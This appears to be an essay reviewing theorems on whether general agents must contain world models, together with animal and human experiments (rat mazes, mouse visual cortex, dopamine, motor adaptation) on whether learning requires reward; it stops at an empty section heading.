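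For an event with P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the formula allows an error of up to 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent with half the best possible success rate needs goals about twice as long for the same guarantee. For rare events, the allowed error can exceed the probability being estimated. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, the error can be about 0.006, six times P, so a competent agent might treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

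The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. To reach the warm room on the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on one-step goals puts no limits on what the probabilities could be. They make a related criticism of the 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. The "model" in that theorem can be a rule that takes the same action in every situation.

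Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random movement, using longer records to make them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. To halve that error, the agents had to manage goals about four times as long.

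The theorem concerns information in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, and doesn't settle what the agent knows in a deeper sense. An enormous table of correct button presses would pass the test as well as a planner would. The theorem also applies however the agent was trained. The agent could have learned about the lever by watching it and then planned its choices, or learned the choices from reward. The theorem shows that an agent needs accurate information to succeed broadly, but leaves open whether it needs reward to acquire that information.

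### Chance, bets and hidden facts

Two later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they see only in part. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent in the lever example can always reach at least half the best possible success rate without knowing how often the lever works. If it tossed a coin to pick its button, it would succeed half the time, and the best possible rate is at most 100%.

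Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average, so it may fail badly at some goals. Nayebi treats each goal as a bet on whether something will happen. The agent's *regret* is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses:

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Here w is the probability that the agent takes the worse side of the bet, and m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. If the event has a 90% chance, m is 0.4, and an agent with 5% regret takes the worse side less than 6% of the time. If the event has a 55% chance, an agent with the same regret can take the worse side about 27% of the time. Low regret is therefore strong evidence that the agent can recognise the better side of a lopsided bet, but only weak evidence that it can do so when the bet is close to a coin-flip.

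For an environment that the agent sees completely, Nayebi derives a limit on the average error in the recovered probabilities. With one convenient choice of a constant in the proof, it is

average error ≤ 1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret + a term that shrinks like 1/n

Longer goals shrink the first and last terms but not the middle one, so an agent with an average regret of 2% could still be wrong by 0.03 on average, no matter how long its goals are.

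When the agent can't see everything, success also requires memory. Two pans may look identical although one left the flame a minute ago and the other has been off it for hours. The best bets on whether touching them will burn are opposite, so an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must bet badly on at least one pan. But a single bet at even odds shows only whether the agent treats the event as more or less than 50% likely. To learn more, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the lotteries have chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An agent that acts on a 70% chance prefers the event to the seven lotteries up to 65% and prefers the other three lotteries to the event, so its choices show that it puts the chance between 65% and 75%.

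Nayebi proves that success on these goals can reveal what an action would bring about, but usually not what would have happened in the same case under a different action. For example, suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Each action has the same chance of recovery either way, so an agent can choose perfectly without knowing whether a particular patient who took the drug would have recovered without it.

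Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The theorems reach strong conclusions because their goals are bets on what will happen, so an agent that is good at all of them is almost by definition good at prediction. The theorems don't guarantee this for an agent trained on a narrower set of rewards.

### The dispute about fitness and truth

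A similar dispute concerns evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, whether or not they perceive the world accurately. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that it therefore shapes perception to guide useful behaviour rather than to estimate the truth. The fitness of an outcome depends on the world, but also on the organism, its state and what it is doing. Mark et al. (2010) compare percepts to icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine by hiding how it works. Such an interface also needs less information, which saves time and energy.

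In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues support this view with a theorem about two ways of choosing between territories. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of each territory, then picks the territory where that state has the highest fitness. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages fitness over all possible states of each territory, weighted by probability, and picks the territory with the highest average.

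Suppose the first territory has a 40% chance of holding the ideal amount of water, worth 10, and a 30% chance each of holding too little or too much, both worth 0. The second territory certainly holds slightly less than the ideal amount, worth 8. "Truth" compares 10 with 8, chooses the first territory and gets 4 on average. "Fitness-only" compares 4 with 8, chooses the second and gets 8.

"Truth" loses here because it ignores every possibility except its best guess. "Fitness-only", as Prakash and colleagues define it, uses all the probabilities from Bayes' rule, so an animal with accurate probabilities could do just as well. The comparison is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but a weak one against accurate belief. Defenders of the interface view can reply that the animal doesn't need the probabilities, because evolution could build in the values 4 and 8 directly. That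 would work as long as the values never changed, and the theorem does assume that the fitness function is fixed and that the animal knows it.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. If the frog only needs to lay eggs, it can perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same, since both are bad for the eggs. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it has to tell these pools apart. As with the two rooms, an error that is harmless for one goal matters when a second goal is added.

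Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evolution. In such simulations, each agent starts with a random rule for turning resources into percepts. The agents that forage best are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring combine the parents' rules with occasional mutations. In earlier simulations with a single goal, interface perception took over the population. Berke and colleagues found that the difference between interface and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

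Their argument also requires perception to be inflexible. If a frog could switch to a different perceptual system whenever it got hungry, it could have a separate interface for each goal. Berke and colleagues argue that perception mostly doesn't work like this. A stick looks much the same whether a person wants to burn it or fight with it. They also argue that evolution couldn't get around the problem by averaging all the goals into a single fitness function and tuning perception to that, because the frog's survival depends on how useful a pool is for what it is doing at the moment, not on the pool's average usefulness.

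Both sides agree that selection works only through fitness, so they disagree largely about how varied an animal's goals are and how far its perception can adapt to each. Berke and colleagues' argument is stronger for animals that use the same senses for many purposes. Their simulations don't address Hoffman's more radical suggestion that space and time may be part of the interface, because the simulated worlds already have properties for the agents to perceive.

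### When observation can't separate cause from effect

A learner cannot settle some facts by observation alone, however much it observes. Suppose two lights, A and B, are each on half the time and agree with each other 80% of the time. A might control B, with B copying it 80% of the time. B might control A in the same way. Or a hidden switch might control both, with each light independently following it about 89% of the time. All three accounts predict that both lights are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, and each is on alone 10% of the time. A learner that only watches can therefore predict the lights as well as possible and still not know which account is right. The accounts make different predictions about what happens when someone sets one of the lights by hand.

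| Test | A controls B | B controls A | Hidden switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch: how often the lights agree | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Turn A on: how often B is on | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Turn B on: how often A is on | 50% | 80% | 50% |

If someone turns A on 20 times, B should be on about 16 times if A controls it and about 10 times if not. Turning B on then distinguishes between the other two accounts. Economists call the problem of telling such accounts apart identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who mostly have records of choices that people made for their own reasons, with reinforcement learning researchers, who can make an agent try whatever actions are needed if they have a simulator.

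The learner doesn't need a reward to learn from these tests. It could toss a coin to decide when to turn A on and learn from whether B came on, even if it didn't care about either light. It could also learn by watching someone else do this. Reward can even make the test misleading. If an agent earns points when both lights are on, it may learn to turn A on only when it has other reasons to expect B to be on. A and B would then come on together even if neither affected the other.

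An agent can also succeed at many goals without knowing which of two features causes the other. Richens and colleagues note that when two features of a situation change together, an agent can plan perfectly from the probabilities of their combined outcomes, and almost any such probabilities fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". The agent would need to know which is true if the environment changed, for example if X were a light and someone replaced it with one that is always on.

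In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), agents explore before they train on a task. Rewards for things such as curiosity influence where they go, but their world model learns only from what they observe there.

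## Experiments with animals

A rat can learn the layout of a maze from what it observes, even if there is no food there, but experimenters have to give it a reason to show what it has learned. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik did this in 1930 with hungry rats in a maze of 14 T-shaped sections. Some rats found food at the end from the first day, and their times improved steadily. Others never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day. *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, reports that these rats caught up with the ones that had found food all along, and even ran faster. Psychologists call this *latent learning* because the knowledge doesn't show until the animal has a use for it.

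The speed of the change is hard to explain if the rats learned only from food. In the simplest multi-step reward learning, each turn takes its value from the next one, so the first meal raises the value of only the last turn, and the second run raises the value of the turn before it. With one choice per section, it would take 14 runs for the food to affect the first choice. A learner that keeps a fading record of its recent turns can raise the value of earlier turns faster, but it also raises the value of any wrong turns it made. A rat that already knows the layout only has to learn where the food is.

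Even so, the rats may have been rewarded during the ten days without food. According to *Tell me why*, getting out of the maze was a small reward in itself. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found two persistent errors, the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement and the claim that behaviourist theories couldn't explain the results. A behaviourist might say, for example, that leaving the maze had taught the rats a slight preference for the correct turns, and that food then gave them a stronger reason to hurry.

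*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes a later study by Karn and Munn in which the type of unrewarded visit strongly affected how rats went on to learn about a reward. Some rats explored the maze for five days, and each visit ended when the rat reached the empty place where the reward would later be. Others got used to confinement without exploring the maze. If rats like leaving the maze, ending every visit at the future reward site could make that site attractive before any food arrives. Ending visits at varied places avoids this problem.

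### Whether exploring is its own reward

A broader objection is that animals enjoy exploring. *Seeking motivation and reward* cites experiments in which rodents learned to perform an action for the chance to explore a place with no food or other conventional reward. Monkeys in a closed chamber did the same for a view of their surroundings. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, thirsty mice went into the maze after 90% of their drinks instead of waiting at the water port for the next one. Mice that weren't thirsty got no obvious reward from the maze, yet they spent nearly half their time in it.

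The labyrinth researchers agree that animals get some intrinsic reward from exploring, but their results don't fit the idea that curiosity works like hunger. The mice were most likely to go back into the maze within a minute of returning to their cage. If exploring satisfied a drive like hunger, which is weakest just after a meal, they would have been least likely to go back in then.

Intrinsic reward may explain why a rat walks through an empty maze, but it doesn't explain how the rat learns the layout. Suppose the rat gets one point of reward for entering any new corridor. The left and right corridors at a junction then earn it the same point, although one leads to the exit and the other to a dead end, so the rat has to learn the difference from what it senses in each. The reward only influences what the rat observes. Maze experiments can't easily remove this influence, since a rat with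 no motivation would stay where it was.

### Links between neutral events

Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by bringing the events to the animal. In *sensory preconditioning*, which W. J. Brogden reported in 1939, an animal first experiences two neutral events together, such as a tone followed by a light, with no reward or punishment. The experimenter then pairs the light with something that matters to the animal, such as food, and finally plays the tone alone. If the animal behaves as though food is coming, it must have connected the tone with the light, because the tone has never come with food.

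This procedure also addresses much of the objection about intrinsic reward. A tone and a light may be mildly interesting, but the experimenter can present them to other animals at separate times. Those animals get about the same interest without the pairing. If only the animals that received the paired tone and light respond to the tone, interest alone can't explain the difference.

The animal may instead connect the tone with food during the second stage, because the light reminds it of the tone. This would still require the animal to have already linked the light and the tone. Either way, the animal learned something about the order of events before any food arrived. The experimenter uses the food to detect this knowledge, but the food can't have produced it.

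Ferrari and colleagues report that mice can learn sequences of sounds without any outside reward or task, and that disrupting activity in the upper part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, impairs this learning. Mice with the disruption could still tell the sounds apart and were as motivated as before, so the disruption affected their learning of the sequences themselves.

### Mice that ran past pictures

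Nuo Li and James DiCarlo looked for learning in the brains of monkeys instead of inferring it from behaviour. They swapped one object on a screen for another while a monkey's eyes were moving toward it. With repetition, neurons in the inferotemporal cortex became worse at distinguishing the two objects at the place where the swaps happened. The neurons seemed to be learning to respond to things that appear in quick succession as if they were the same object. But the monkeys received rewards for looking, so reward might have been necessary to enable this learning.

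Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, removed that reward in mice. They held each mouse's head still while it ran on a floating ball, surrounded by screens showing a virtual corridor four metres long. The walls of one corridor showed part of a photograph of leaves, for example, and those of another showed circles. In both corridors, the mouse heard a sound at a random point. For the "task" mice, the sound meant that water was available, but only in one corridor. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation of water much more in the rewarded corridor than in the other.

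Other mice ran through the same corridors and heard the same sounds for a similar period, but they received no water there and weren't thirsty, because the researchers didn't restrict their water. A control group saw corridors with striped walls, so the researchers could check whether practice with virtual corridors was enough to change the brain in the same way.

Zhong and colleagues recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once, across many visual areas. For each neuron, they measured how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

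d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average responses in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron that averages 5 among leaves and 4 among circles, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, has a d′ of 0.5. The researchers called a neuron selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. They used only data from when the mice were running, which excluded the pauses in which the task mice drank.

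After training, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain, both in the four task mice (p = 0.007) and in the nine mice that got no water (p = 0.0003). The three mice that saw stripes showed no clear change. These tests compare each group before and after training, so they are good evidence that the medial areas changed without reward, but weaker evidence that they changed by the same amount with and without reward, especially with so few task mice.

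The researchers then showed the mice a different part of the leaf photograph. The task mice licked at first, as if it meant water, but it never did, and they stopped after about another week. By then, more neurons in their medial areas distinguished the two leaf pictures than in mice that had never seen them. The same was true of the unrewarded mice. These mice had never received water with either picture, so a difference in reward couldn't have taught their neurons to separate the two.

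The mice seem to have learned the look of the walls rather than a sequence of places. If they had learned a sequence, neurons should have fired in a similar order in the two leaf corridors, and they didn't. The task mice also licked about as much as before when sections of the rewarded corridor were swapped, which suggests that they recognised the pictures even in new positions.

### A signal that did need reward

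Only in the task mice, some neurons in the anterior visual areas, which lie further forward, became active in the rewarded corridor and went quiet when water arrived. Zhong and colleagues found these neurons by comparing trials in which the sound came early with trials in which it came late. A neuron that tracks the expectation of water should stay active longer on the late trials. The number of such neurons rose after training in the task mice (p = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded mice (p = 0.71).

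The activity of these neurons was linked to the mouse's expectation of water and did not simply drive licking. It began to rise several seconds before the first lick and fell after the sound, just when licking increased. When the second leaf picture was new, the neurons were more active on trials when the mouse licked than when it didn't. They stopped responding to that picture once the mice had learned that it brought no water. The medial neurons showed no such link with expectation. One part of the visual system thus seems to have learned what the walls looked like and another part whether they signalled water, and only the second kind of learning needed water.

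### Does the unrewarded learning help?

A change in neurons is stronger evidence of knowledge if the animal can use it. Zhong and colleagues therefore let 11 new mice run through picture corridors for ten days without reward, while 7 others ran through striped corridors and 5 had no experience of virtual corridors. All the mice then trained for five days on a task in which one of two picture corridors offered water in its second half. The researchers taught the pretrained mice to use the water spout when no pictures were showing, so that they would not connect the pictures with water.

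Mice that had already seen the pictures generally learned faster. One of them licked in both corridors at first and stopped licking in the unrewarded one after about ten trials. By the fifth day, all three groups were good at the task, so unrewarded experience sped up learning but wasn't necessary for it.

The evidence that the pictures themselves helped is weaker than the evidence that pretraining helped. The mice that had seen pictures differed clearly from the untrained mice on the first two days (p = 0.005 and 0.006), but from the mice that had seen stripes on only one day of the five (p = 0.035). Zhong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several days, and the usual correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. That was the first day the mice had to lick for their water, when an advantage would be most likely to show. But the mice that had seen stripes also differed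 from the untrained mice on the first day (p = 0.008), so some of the benefit probably came from getting used to virtual corridors.

The mouse study answers much of the objection to Li and DiCarlo's experiments. The unrewarded mice got no water for looking, and they had little choice about where to look because the screens filled most of their view. They may still have found running rewarding. The corridor moved only while they ran, and the researchers took the running wheels out of the cages, hoping the mice would run longer on the ball. But running felt the same in both corridors, so any pleasure in it couldn't have taught the mice to tell leaves from circles. The brain may still need some general reward or arousal before it can learn from its senses at all.

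### Reward in the primary visual cortex

Reward made a clear difference in an earlier experiment. Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, showed mice stripes at a single angle for 15 minutes a day over five days. Before and after this training, they tested how neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision, responded to stripes at four angles. They varied whether the mice got water as a reward and whether the stripes moved in step with the mouse's running, with nine mice in each group.

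| What the mice saw | Moved with running? | Water | Neurons selective for the repeated stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stripes | – | None | No clear change |
| Stripes drifting on one screen | No | None | Fewer |
| Striped corridor | Yes | None | No clear change |
| Replay of a striped corridor | No | None | No clear change |
| Striped corridor | Yes | For licking in the right place | More |
| Replay of a striped corridor | No | For licking in the right place | More |
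| Replay of a striped corridor | No | At random | More |

For the mice that learned the task in a corridor that moved with them, a statistical decoder became about 10% more accurate at identifying the repeated stripes from the activity of individual neurons. Its accuracy for perpendicular stripes did not clearly differ between the groups.

Mice in the random-water group saw stripes at only one angle during the five days, and the water came at unpredictable moments, so it carried no information about the stripes. Yet it still strengthened the response to them. Henschke and colleagues also paired stripes at a second angle with the same reward, and the neurons became better at distinguishing the two angles. Since the reward was the same for both, it couldn't have indicated how they differed. Reward seems to have marked what was on the screen as worth learning or keeping, which fits Byrnes's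 suggestion that it changes the learning rate.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that many changes attributed to training on a task might have happened without it. This doesn't explain Henschke and colleagues' result, because their unrewarded mice saw the same stripes for as long as the rewarded mice but didn't change in the same way. In both studies, unrewarded exposure didn't increase the number of selective neurons in the primary visual cortex. The results for rewarded mice differ, since Zhong and colleagues found little overall change in that area even when the mice got water as a reward. Zhong and colleagues think differences in the tasks or the measurements may explain this.

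The studies also differ in ways that could matter for unrewarded learning. Photographs of leaves and circles contain more to learn than a single set of stripes, and Zhong and colleagues' mice saw them for weeks. Most of the growth in selective neurons was in the medial areas, which Henschke and colleagues didn't record. Henschke and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier studies of the primary visual cortex. In some, daily exposure to a picture without reward strengthened the response to it, and in others it weakened the response. The experiments support the view that reward can help a sensory area represent something, but they don't show that every sensory area needs it.

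### Pigeons that categorise against their interest

Food rewards can teach pigeons to peck at photographs that contain people and ignore photographs that don't, and the pigeons apply this to photographs they have never seen. Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, review 50 years of this research and argue that the birds may learn mainly by changing how they use the output of their visual areas, rather than by changing the areas themselves.

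In one task, the experimenters divided each of two categories between two response keys, making four keys in all. If the categories were cars and flowers, some cars would belong to key 1 and the rest to key 2, while the flowers would be divided between keys 3 and 4. A bird that guesses gets 25% right. A bird that knows only which two keys go with each category gets 50%, and one that memorises each photograph can get 100%. The birds learned the categories first and the individual photographs later. Reward could still explain this order, since a bird that uses the categories is rewarded more often than one that guesses.

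In another version of the task, the experimenters rewarded pecks at some members of a category and never at others. Early in training, the pigeons pecked at both sets equally often. The food gave them no reason to treat the two sets alike, so they must have grouped the objects by how similar they looked. Pigeons also learn more slowly when experimenters assign objects to groups at random, which again suggests that the categories don't come from food alone.

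Reward affects whether pigeons use a category. Pigeons quickly learned to peck at scenes with people when those scenes brought food. When food came only for scenes without people, they learned as slowly as they learned random groupings, although both versions require telling the same two kinds of scene apart. Soto and Wasserman suggest that pigeons learn about the category as a whole only when responses to it bring reward. If so, food partly determines which categories pigeons learn, although similarity also shapes what they learn. The result can't show how clearly the birds saw the people in the slow version, because pecking reveals only the distinctions they act on.

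### Kittens that moved and kittens that rode

An animal that only watches lacks both reward and the link between its own movements and what it sees. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein separated movement from visual exposure in an experiment with pairs of kittens. One kitten walked around a small striped enclosure. Its harness was connected to a carriage that carried the other kitten along a matching path, so both saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

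The walking kittens later put out their paws when an experimenter lowered them toward a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The riding kittens generally didn't, although they began to after a period of moving about freely in the light. Food did not account for the difference. Riding could not teach the kittens to predict how the view changes when they move themselves. The experiment is therefore evidence that some learning needs action, but not that learning needs reward.

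It is unclear what the riding kittens failed to learn. They may have seen the drop but not known how to guide their paws by sight, or they may have paid less attention because nothing they did affected the view. Either way, Zhong and colleagues' mice learned without water but not by watching passively, since they had some control over the corridor's speed by running or stopping. Henschke and colleagues' mice, unlike the kittens, didn't need to control what they saw, since reward strengthened their responses to the stripes whether or not the stripes moved with them. Responding to a pattern and using sight to guide a paw may need different kinds of experience.

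### Does dopamine signal only value?

Removing food from an experiment leaves the brain's own reward system in place. If dopamine is the brain's reward signal, and animals need it even to learn about neutral events, then reward may be necessary for learning.

*Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) describes classic experiments in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys as they received juice. Unexpected juice made the neurons fire faster. Once a picture reliably came before the juice, the neurons responded to the picture and no longer to the juice. When the expected juice didn't arrive, the neurons fired more slowly than usual.

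This is how a reward prediction error would behave. The error is positive when the juice is a surprise and zero once the picture has made the monkey expect it. The positive error then occurs when the picture appears, because the picture is now the first sign that juice is coming. If the expected juice doesn't arrive, the error is negative. A neuron that responded to pleasure itself would keep responding to the juice however well the monkey predicted it.

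Even this signal depends on beliefs. In a mouse experiment that Diederen and Fletcher describe, a smell led to a reward on 90% of trials, after a delay that varied. The longer the mouse waits, the more reason it has to think that no reward is coming. The chance of that starts at 10%. It rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%, by the time half of the rewards would normally have arrived, and to about 92% by the time 99% would have. A reward at that point is a big surprise, and the dopamine neurons did respond most to the latest rewards. To compute the reward error, the mouse's brain needs to estimate how likely it is that a reward is still coming.

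In 2017, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested whether dopamine also helps rats learn about events with no value. They used an effect called *blocking*. If an animal already knows that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that is later presented with the tone, because it already expects the food and has no error to learn from. Sharpe and colleagues replaced the food with a neutral cue. Their rats first learned that one cue led to another, and then learned little about an extra cue added to the first.

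The researchers then activated dopamine neurons just as the expected event began, and this time the rats learned that the extra cue led to the event. To test this, the researchers later paired the event with food and checked whether the extra cue sent the rats looking for food. In a separate experiment, they suppressed the dopamine neurons as one neutral cue gave way to the next, and the rats failed to learn the link. They concluded that brief bursts of dopamine activity are sufficient and necessary for this kind of learning.

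If blocking happens with neutral cues, without reward, then its presence can't show that an animal was learning from reward. This is also a reason to be careful with how Ferrari and colleagues contrast blocking, which they present as typical of reward learning, with *learning augmentation*, which has turned up in experiments without reward. In augmentation, adding a new cue to one that already predicts an event makes an animal learn more about the new cue.

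### What the dopamine result means

In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) review experiments on rats and people that test whether dopamine signals only value. Like Stalnaker and colleagues, they conclude that brief bursts of dopamine carry much richer information.

Two studies suggest that a preconditioned cue makes a rat think of a particular food, and that the rat hasn't simply learned to like the cue. This matters because someone who thinks dopamine signals only value could argue that the artificial burst made the extra cue seem good, and that the rats looked for food for that reason. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum tested a related possibility with ordinary sensory preconditioning, and found that rats would work to get a cue that had come with food, but not one that had only come before such a cue. Hart and colleagues found that rats respond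 less to a preconditioned cue when the food at the end of the chain has lost its appeal.

Another reply is that novelty is a kind of reward. Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed in 2002 that dopamine responses to new things act as a bonus that encourages exploration. On this view, a rat that hears an unfamiliar tone gets a small reward even if the experimenter provides none. This is hard to rule out for natural dopamine responses, and it would mean that few "value-neutral" experiments are entirely neutral for the animal. But a novelty bonus doesn't specify which event follows which, so it would direct the rat's learning without supplying the content of what it learns.

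The artificial bursts support the same conclusion. The stimulation carried no information about the cues, and the same burst could presumably have helped the rat learn about a different pair. The information about which cue led to which event had to come from the rat's senses. Such a burst could work by prompting the rest of the brain to learn from whatever is happening at that moment. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman reported in 2023 that dopamine adjusts how fast mice learn from their actions. This role is similar, but their evidence concerns actions, not links between neutral events.

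The suppression experiment is the best evidence here that a rat's brain needs something like a reward signal to form accurate beliefs, but it shows a need for dopamine, not for valence. Animals will repeat an action that triggers their dopamine neurons, so dopamine activity can work as a reward when it follows something the animal does. In Sharpe and colleagues' neutral stage, however, one cue followed another regardless of what the rats did. Silencing the dopamine neurons may therefore have blocked a sensory error signal instead of a reward.

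## Experiments with people

People can report where they think something is as well as act on that belief, so an experimenter can check whether a change in behaviour came with a change in belief. *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* (Izawa and Shadmehr, 2011) did this with reaching movements. Volunteers held the handle of a robotic arm and moved it quickly through a target 10 centimetres away. A screen hid their own arm, and a cursor represented the hand. The experimenters rotated the cursor's path by one more degree every 40 reaches, up to 8 degrees. Moving the hand straight ahead now sent the cursor slightly to the left, so people had to reach to the right to hit the target.

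Seven volunteers saw a cursor throughout each reach, and seven others never saw it. When a volunteer in either group hit the target, it exploded on the screen and the volunteer gained a point. This was the only feedback for the group without a cursor. Both groups changed their reaches by about the same amount, 7.63 degrees with the cursor and 7.49 without it.

Before and after this training, the researchers tested where people thought their hand had been. Volunteers reached with the right hand without seeing the cursor. After that hand returned to the start, they pointed with the left hand to where it had crossed the target area. After training, the people who had seen the cursor during training judged their hand to have been 8.8 degrees to the left of its real position. For the people who had learned only from hits and misses, the estimates did not clearly change (p = 0.8).

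The new estimate of the hand's position was wrong. People who reached 8 degrees to the right and saw the cursor go through the target came to believe that their hand had gone through it too. People who never saw a cursor had no misleading feedback, so they kept roughly the sense of position they started with. The experiment shows that sensory errors can change a prediction, but they make it more accurate only if the sensory information is reliable. Reward didn't reveal the mistake either, because the task required only the cursor to hit the target. The cursor group succeeded on more than 95% of reaches while misjudging the hand's position by almost 9 degrees.

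### Blurring the sensory signal

A hit or a miss gives much less information than a moving cursor, so the people without a cursor may have used an unusual strategy. Izawa and Shadmehr therefore tested 11 more people, who saw the cursor for only a fifth of a second at the end of each reach.

| Feedback, besides hit or miss | Reaches that hit | Shift in estimated hand position |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor throughout | Over 95% | 8.8 degrees |
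| Cursor at the end only | 83% | In between |
| None | 76% | No clear change |

This group also learned to compensate for the rotation. People then reached toward targets in other directions without feedback. Learning from hits alone transferred less to these directions than learning with the cursor did. Among the 11 people who saw only the end of the reach, those whose learning transferred more widely also tended to misjudge their hand's position more, as they would if they relied more on the sensory error. With so few people, the size of this correlation is uncertain.

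Izawa and Shadmehr explain the pattern with a model in which the learner gives less weight to sensory errors when the feedback is unclear. In its simplest form, the weight is

weight = U / (U + N)

where U is the learner's uncertainty about its own estimate and N is the noise in the feedback, both measured as variances. If U is 4 and N is 1, the weight is 0.8, and a 5-degree mismatch changes the estimate by 4 degrees. If N is 36, the weight is 0.1 and the same mismatch changes it by half a degree. The learner then has to find successful reaches through trial and error. When the researchers fitted their model to the data, it attributed 7.82 degrees of the cursor group's learning to sensory errors and 0.26 to reward. For the people who saw only the end of the reach, the figures were 4.53 and 3.33. These figures depend on the model's assumption that the two kinds of learning simply add up.

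The experiment shows that reward alone can change what people do without a detectable change in where they think their hand is. It doesn't show that the cursor would have been enough without the explosions, because the cursor group saw those too.

### Did people mispredict their hand, or misfeel it?

A shift in the pointing test could reflect a change in what people predicted from their own movement or in what they felt in their arm. In *Separating Predicted and Perceived Sensory Consequences of Motor Learning*, 't Hart and Henriques (2016) distinguished between these by having a robot move the hand. When a robot moves a person's arm, the person has no motor command from which to predict its position but can still feel where it is. After 21 people adapted to a 30-degree rotation, their estimates of the hand's position shifted by 8.2 degrees when they moved the hand themselves and by 5.8 degrees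 when the robot moved it. These figures come from the version in which the hand returned to the start before people pointed, as in Izawa and Shadmehr's test.

Most of the shift was therefore probably a change in where people felt their hand was. This weakens Izawa and Shadmehr's claim that the test measures a prediction, but it matters little for the role of reward, since a mismatch between what people saw and felt can change either the prediction or the felt position. A prediction from the motor command still seems to play some part. In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people move a cursor by pushing on a fixed handle, and they adapted to a misleading cursor even though their hands never moved.

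A signal of success can also change perception if it contains information about position. In Langenberg, Bayer and Zimmermann (2023), *Active production and passive observation of hand movements shift visual hand location*, people wearing a virtual-reality headset pointed to a remembered target, and a buzz signalled when they had reached it. The researchers gradually shifted the buzz until it came 10 centimetres before the target. People began to point short of the target, and later judged a virtual image of that hand to be further from the body than before. A separate test with 11 people found no clear change in where they felt the hand to be. The buzz signalled the hand's position as well as success, so it could produce a sensory error as well as a reward.

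### After-effects

Researchers can also test for a changed belief by removing the rotation and telling people that it is gone. Someone who was deliberately aiming to one side can stop immediately, but someone whose sense of how the hand moves the cursor has changed will keep missing for a while, which is called an *after-effect*.

Kunavar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations*, compared three groups of eight people learning to counter a 30-degree rotation. One group saw the cursor throughout, another saw only where the reach ended and whether it hit, and the third found out only whether it hit. All three groups learned. When an arrow on the screen changed to show that the rotation had gone, the people who had seen the cursor throughout still reached well to one side. This after-effect was smaller in the other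 two groups. The paper's discussion describes these two groups as having no after-effect, but their reaches still differed from their normal ones (p = 0.008 for each group).

The researchers then switched the rotation's direction at random, using an arrow to show the direction before each reach. The people who had trained with the full cursor made large errors, although they had practised both directions. The other two groups coped easily. Learning from sensory errors seems to have been less flexible here, because people couldn't set aside what they had learned when the arrow changed.

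This replicates the broad pattern that Izawa and Shadmehr found, but it is weaker evidence about belief because Kunavar and colleagues didn't ask people where their hand was. People who saw the end of the reach also knew the size and direction of their error, yet their after-effects resembled those of people who knew only whether they had hit. The difference may therefore depend on seeing the cursor during the movement, or on the arrows, which made it easy to aim deliberately. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* gives another reason for caution. People in its experiments saw feedback only after a delay, which prevents the usual recalibration, but they still had after-effects of 10 to 14 degrees because they had unknowingly changed where they aimed.

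### Learning that spoils success

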